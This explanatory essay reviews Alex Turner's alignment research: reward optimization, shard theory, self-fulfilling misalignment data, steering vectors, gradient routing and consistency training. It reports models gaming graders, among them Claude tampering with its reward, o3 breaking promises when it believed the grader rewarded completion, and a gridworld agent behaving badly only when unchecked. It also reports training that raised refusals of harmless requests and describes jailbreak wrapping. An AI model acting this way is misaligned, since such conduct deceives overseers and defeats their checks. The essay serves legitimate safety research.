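As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. Such rare tampering fits his prediction but supports it only weakly, since a model might seek reward and still not think of tampering. Turner himself says that researchers have no reliable test for why a model acted as it did. Even if a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it could be using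 the words loosely, imitating text about AI, or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal.

Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent's main goals form early in reinforcement learning, before it knows about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. This seems true of children, who love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns the concept of reward during pretraining, when it is trained to predict text, before reinforcement learning begins. By the essay's logic, reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward.

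Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models know about reward early, and they may also have learned a stereotype that clever AIs seek it. He also thinks giving a model a chosen priority has proved easier than he expected, and that priority could be reward.

Turner still predicts that no system will spontaneously become a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, he says, a published result would have to show a system that, across varied tasks, chooses to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time when the alternative is doing the task without reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. Disproving his other prediction would also require evidence that stereotypes about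 AI did not cause the result, such as a replication in a model that had never read about AI.

These criteria are clear, but they require a system to try to interfere with the reward signal, which his own definition of a reward optimizer does not require. A system could sacrifice every task to please its grader without refuting either prediction, as long as it never tried to deceive or tamper with the grader.

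### What models do when they know the grader's taste

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then did the same job. If the first copy favoured finishing the task over honesty more than the second did, beliefs about the grader were influencing behaviour. The researchers used documents because a capable model might have recognised a test if the prompt had stated the preferences.

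To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one coding environment, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The models also increasingly followed the grader on trivial matters of coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the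 average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes, as Christiano's argument implied. It doesn't meet Turner's criteria, because breaking the promise completed the task, so the model never had to choose between task and reward. The measure also can't distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from those that use it as a means to something else.

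In one transcript that comes nearer, a user asked for an odd number, and the model had data describing a grader that rewarded even ones regardless of the request. But Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked their transcripts. They also describe an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Turner's prediction still stands, but anyone who took the 2022 essay to mean that trained models would take little account of their graders was wrong about o3.

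### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, set out their theory of situation-dependent motives in a series of posts that also included the reward essay. Turner reduces it to three postulates:

1. A policy works from intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars.
2. Influences on its decisions specialise, so that each becomes active when certain abstractions are present. These influences are the shards.
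3. The system's overall behaviour comes from all the active shards together.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke. This creates a friendship shard, an influence that becomes active in similar situations. The theory also explains why people care more about those they can see. Someone's concern for their friend Bill probably formed when they were with him, so seeing him activates it most strongly. The explanation is plausible, but many other theories of human feeling would predict the same thing.

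A companion post, *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome*, argues that genes cannot specify such values directly. Genes can wire in a response to something simple, such as a sweet taste. But the brain learns the concept of a friend from experience, and genes cannot encode in advance which neurons will hold it. If people have to learn their values, studying human upbringing may help us train AI. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective based on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

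Christiano doubted the premise because people's fear of death and desire for their children's success did not look to him like products of learning from reward. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) accepts that the emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations where they formed. A LessWrong commenter added that people acquire most of their values through language and social life. These are serious gaps. For example, a person can start sending money to strangers on another continent after reading an argument about them, without ever having had a rewarding encounter with them.

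### What the theory implies for design

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, which means writing down an objective that is safe to maximise, and inner alignment, which means getting the network to adopt it. In another companion post, Turner says he thinks this turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. The objective would have to be free of loopholes however hard the AI optimised for it, and the network would have to adopt exactly that objective, which he doubts training can achieve. He would rather ask how to grow good cognition inside the network. An early version of his reward essay said "there's only an inner alignment problem", but he later revised this to say there is only one question.

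Turner has similar objections to building an agent that aims to find the plan some evaluator rates highest. Such an agent gains from any plan that fools the evaluator, and a smarter agent will find more of these plans. An agent that cares about diamonds also has to judge its plans, but fooling its own judgement would leave it with fewer diamonds.

It is hard to train an agent to care about diamonds. In *A Shot at the Diamond-Alignment Problem*, Turner describes in detail how training might do it, with people pressing a "+1 reward" button to reinforce a robot. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner gave no reason why the AI would not game the specification. For example, a robot that passes off glass as diamond gets the same reward. Turner's own point about selection strengthens this criticism, because if training favours everything that accompanies reward, it favours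 caring about things that look like diamonds as much as caring about real ones.

Turner does not think an AI needs a perfect mixture of shards. He calls alignment a "game of inches" because the stronger an AI's concern for people, the more their welfare will count in its decisions. This is reassuring only if the mixture stays roughly stable as the AI becomes more capable.

In October 2024 Turner judged shard theory "broadly correct", and he sees his team's study of a maze-solving network as evidence for it. He finds it harder, though, to say what a chatbot's shards are than what a person's are. He regretted that he and Pope had not stated their claims as clear propositions, which critics could have attacked more easily, and wished they had called it the "shard frame". "Frame" does seem the better word, since it is hard to name an observation that would refute the three postulates.

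### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Turner's worry that models learn a stereotype of reward-chasing AI is part of a wider concern that training a model to predict text about AIs with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. He makes this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. The article cites a model trained on text saying that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. Anthropic also found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because it had been trained on the transcripts.

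Some LessWrong readers objected that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception for itself. Turner replied that he worried text describing AIs as deceptive might make them deceive, and that he was not trying to keep them ignorant of deception. Another reader feared that people would use the argument to silence warnings about AI, and Turner added a notice saying that companies should change how they train models and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

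In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, that showed AIs behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in situations like those in the article-based questions. They wrote no documents for the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

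| Training text | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of good examples carried over to the textbook questions, but the harm from bad ones did not. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped on both sets, which supports Turner. However, the filtered model still chose the bad action fairly often, so such text is unlikely to be the only cause. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, and an agent carrying out tasks may behave differently.

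AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually appears only when the prophecy is very prominent in training and developers do little afterwards to correct it. Tice and colleagues found partial support for this. After they trained all four models further on conversations and preferences, the one pretrained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. But the benefit of good examples also lasted. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

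Anthropic researchers found in an experiment that models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in other ways. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the association between reward hacking and being bad. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what it has already read about the rewarded behaviour.

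## Experiments on steering and shaping neural networks

When a network processes an input, each layer computes numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Activations change with every input, while the network's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Turner's first experiments, in early 2023, tested shard theory on a trained network and led him to edit its activations while it ran.

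### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had already trained a suitable network while studying how agents learn goals other than the intended one. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, receiving an image of the whole maze at every step. In training, it got a reward of 10 when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past it towards the top right.

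Members of Turner's team each wrote down predictions before seeing their results, and he invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He asked them how likely the network was to have a single objective, several context-dependent goals, or something stranger, and how few activations one would have to edit to redirect the mouse. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

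Turner proposed only one behavioural test in advance, and it concerned the agent's distance from the cheese. An agent that simply discounts delayed rewards should care how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks in the picture. Shard theory suggested that visual closeness would matter too, because seeing the cheese nearby would activate the motive to get it.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, confirmed this in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps. The team had expected the mouse to favour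 the cheese more when the fork was close to the training corner, but after accounting for the other distances they found the opposite and could not explain it. In some mazes the mouse settled in a spot that was neither the cheese nor the corner.

The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, they found eleven whose positive values followed it. To check what these eleven channels carried, they replaced the channels' values with those from a second maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The eleven channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, with a little other information.

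Setting one activation out of 32,768 to 5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. The activation was in one of the eleven channels that track cheese, where cheese normally produces values of around 0.6. The edit worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

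Turner also suggested recording the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and taking the difference. The team subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. A random vector of similar size only made the mouse's movements incoherent.

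Subtracting the vector seems more likely to have hidden the cheese from the rest of the network than to have reduced a desire for it. Adding the vector, which should have strengthened such a desire, did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. A LessWrong commenter had a similar doubt about the channel that redirected the mouse, and asked why Turner's team called it part of a motivation when it might just encode where the cheese is.

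The study shows that training on one reward failed to give this network a single goal to pursue everywhere, and that its choices depended on the situation in partly predictable ways. This is what shard theory would predict. However, the cheese and the corner always went together in training, so training did little to teach the network to prefer one over the other. Another commenter predicted that a slightly different training process would produce a pure cheese-finder. The effect of visual closeness may also come from the architecture, since this kind of network builds up its view of the maze from small neighbouring patches, and in that case the effect is weak evidence about motives.

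In a later experiment, a master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a smaller network on a game with up to three keys and a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that the network used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation, rather than a separate set for each. In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, matching the order that the locks had required during training. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. The original network may have had distinct cheese channels only because cheese was the only target in its mazes.

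### Adding a vector to a language model

After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner put a 60% probability on the claim that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He cut this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65%. He now calls this his most successful prediction. The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 ran a separate optimisation to find a vector for each sentence they wanted a model to produce.

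Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did without the search. Their method, activation addition, has five steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at one layer, h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract the second from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a number c, which sets the strength.
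5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations h at the same layer, and let the model continue writing.

The new activations are h + c(h₊ − h₋). The researchers choose the layer and the strength c by trial and error. Adding the love vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

On GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of the steered texts contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect on toxic language was smaller. On Meta's older OPT model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompt meant to reduce toxicity raised it to 0.200. But the steered text was less fluent and less relevant. On the newer Llama 3, toxicity fell only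 from 0.114 to 0.108.

A direction found from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because the prompts differ in more than the intended respect. To reduce this noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter matches the target behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, and the other matches its opposite. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter over all pairs, then added the result to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt.

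They compared this with a system prompt, a standing instruction to show the behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer that matched the behaviour, across 50 new questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | No intervention | Vector subtracted | Vector added | System prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
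| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector beat the prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two beat the prompt alone on five. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score it was supposed to raise.

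The vectors did less well against finetuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to open-ended questions. Finetuning alone produced more of the desired behaviour than the vector alone on five of the seven behaviours, even though they had not tuned the finetuning settings. Sycophancy was the striking exception, as finetuning towards sycophantic multiple-choice answers reduced the rating for open-ended ones from 0.58 to 0, while the vector raised it to 1.26.

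They also report that steering barely harms general ability. On a broad knowledge test with two options per question, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the averages for the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. But random guessing would give 0.50, so a fall to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Larger multipliers also made the text noticeably worse.

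### When steering stops paying

The method adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the same setting can then have different effects in different contexts. Braun (2026) found in his thesis that steering works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the training pairs pointed in similar directions, so researchers can spot some bad vectors before using them. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found them unreliable too, with results that varied substantially from model to model.

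Turner himself produced the most informative negative result. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini more truthful with steering vectors. Averaging over pairs had worked on Gemini 1.0 but did not seem to carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they trained a vector to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, using 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

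On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, raised it by 17.8 points, and combining LoRA with the vector raised it by 19.

Then Google updated the model. The vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but examples in the prompt now brought it to 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. An internal client who had preferred the steered model now preferred the one with a system prompt. An apparent improvement on a second test turned out to come from reversed answer labels. The researchers also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA, since the vector may have learned only patterns in how that test's answers were written. They ended the project and, in the LessWrong copy of their report, called the result "largely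 negative".

The vector had hardly weakened, but the model had become much better at learning from its prompt. Turner and Kurzeja say in hindsight that the model's first version was unusually poor at this. The same weakness may explain some of steering's advantage on Llama 2, an even older model. A case for steering therefore has to rest on something that prompts and finetuning do badly. One candidate is the search for hidden behaviour. A group that Turner mentored developed ways to elicit latent behaviours from a language model by learning changes to its activations without labelled examples.

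### Choosing where a network learns

Steering works with whatever training has left in the network. Turner and his mentees also tried to influence what training puts there, and where.

For each training example, the learning algorithm works out how much to adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), another paper Turner co-wrote, describes a method for blocking some of these adjustments. The researchers attach a mask to each example, usually made of ones and zeros, that lets the adjustments reach only one region of the network. The whole network still takes part in making the prediction. Examples about viruses, for instance, can adjust only a chosen group of neurons, which the researchers later delete.

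Removing the virus examples from the training data instead would require finding them all, whereas gradient routing seems to need fewer labels. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations of a small language model. Unrouted words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, an effect the researchers call absorption. Once training on the routed examples has built a useful feature in one place, the network uses it on related examples too, which leaves less error to correct and so less pressure to build the feature elsewhere.

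The researchers tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it knew about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, routing followed by deletion removed more of the topic than retraining from scratch on the filtered data. When they had labelled all of them, filtering was the most robust to later retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it got.

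Their largest model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the region. At first this hurt the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on biology text. They then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text to repair it, and afterwards on two biology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. Its prediction error was still about 7% higher than before the deletion on biology text, and about 1% higher on ordinary text. The difference remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement. This supports absorption, but a 7% increase in prediction error falls far short of showing that a model could no longer help someone make a weapon.

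Another experiment concerns graders that miss things. An agent in a 5-by-5 grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The trainers wanted it to choose diamonds, but they could see which square it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could check and to go to nearby ghosts when they could not. No reward function could have fixed this, because the reward in unchecked episodes could not depend on which square the agent had reached.

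Cloud and colleagues gave the network a diamond module and a ghost module. In the checked episodes, they sent each update to the module for the square the agent had reached, and after training they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares open to checking, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many. The approach depends on the agent still behaving coherently after losing a module, which is easy to arrange in a tiny grid but may not be easy in a large model. The results also depend heavily on which data the researchers route and where they send it. Partial oversight can also mislead in language models. A later group that Turner mentored found that training a model against a monitor that sees only the model's outputs can still make the model's visible reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

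### Unlearning that survives retraining

Gradient routing has to be applied while a model is first learning. Developers more often want to remove an ability from a model they already have. The usual unlearning methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little retraining brings it back. A group that Turner mentored in early 2025 addressed this problem with distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. They first applied ordinary unlearning, then distilled the result into a network with random starting parameters, which was much harder to retrain in the unwanted ability.

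This is because the suppressed ability survives in the old network's parameters but no longer shows in its outputs, and the new network learns only from the outputs. Distillation takes a lot of computing power, though the group also showed how to reduce this by giving up some robustness. AI companies already distil some of their models before release, and for those they would only need to add the unlearning step before distillation.

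### Consistency training

Turner's last major experiment at Google DeepMind dealt with two familiar chatbot failures, sycophancy and jailbreaks. A sycophantic model gives a wrong answer because the user prefers it, even though it answers correctly when asked plainly. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to agree to a dangerous request it would normally refuse by wrapping the request in a role-play or other distracting text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the plain prompt to produce training data for the wrapped one.

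They compared two variants. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the plain one. Their own variant, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to have the same activations on both prompts over their shared ending. A quick test suggested that ACT might work. When they copied activations from the plain prompt into a small model as it read the wrapped one, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

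The table shows how each method affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns give the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests. The last two give the share of harmless requests that the model answered, on two sets written to look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
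| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated the attacks in the first set, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 2% to 27% on WildJailbreak. Ordinary users would see a smaller increase, since few of their requests look dangerous. Irpan and colleagues also left out the examples that developers normally add to prevent needless refusals, and some milder settings of BCT reduced helpfulness less. Still, BCT made the model more cautious in general as well as more consistent, since a model that had learned only to ignore the wrapping would have kept answering the harmless requests.

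The researchers had expected ACT either to fail outright or to do much better than BCT, and they say they were wrong. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, though Gemini had little room to improve. BCT raised the share of questions on which Gemini resisted the user's wrong answer from 86.0% to 89.2%.

Their other argument for consistency training is that a model's own answers never go out of date, whereas stored answers may come from a weaker model or reflect old guidelines. The evidence for this is mixed. Training Gemini on sycophancy data from the much older GPT-3.5 cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%. But in the jailbreak experiment, training on answers from the previous Gemini preserved more helpfulness than BCT did, though it also let more attacks through.

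BCT is closely related to recontextualization, which Turner and a group of mentees proposed in 2025 as a remedy for specification gaming. In recontextualization, the model answers a prompt that encourages good behaviour, and is then trained as if it had given that answer to a prompt that asked for bad behaviour. Both methods can only extend good behaviour that the model already shows in some context. If the model answered a dangerous request when asked plainly, consistency training would teach it to answer the wrapped version too, so Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain form.
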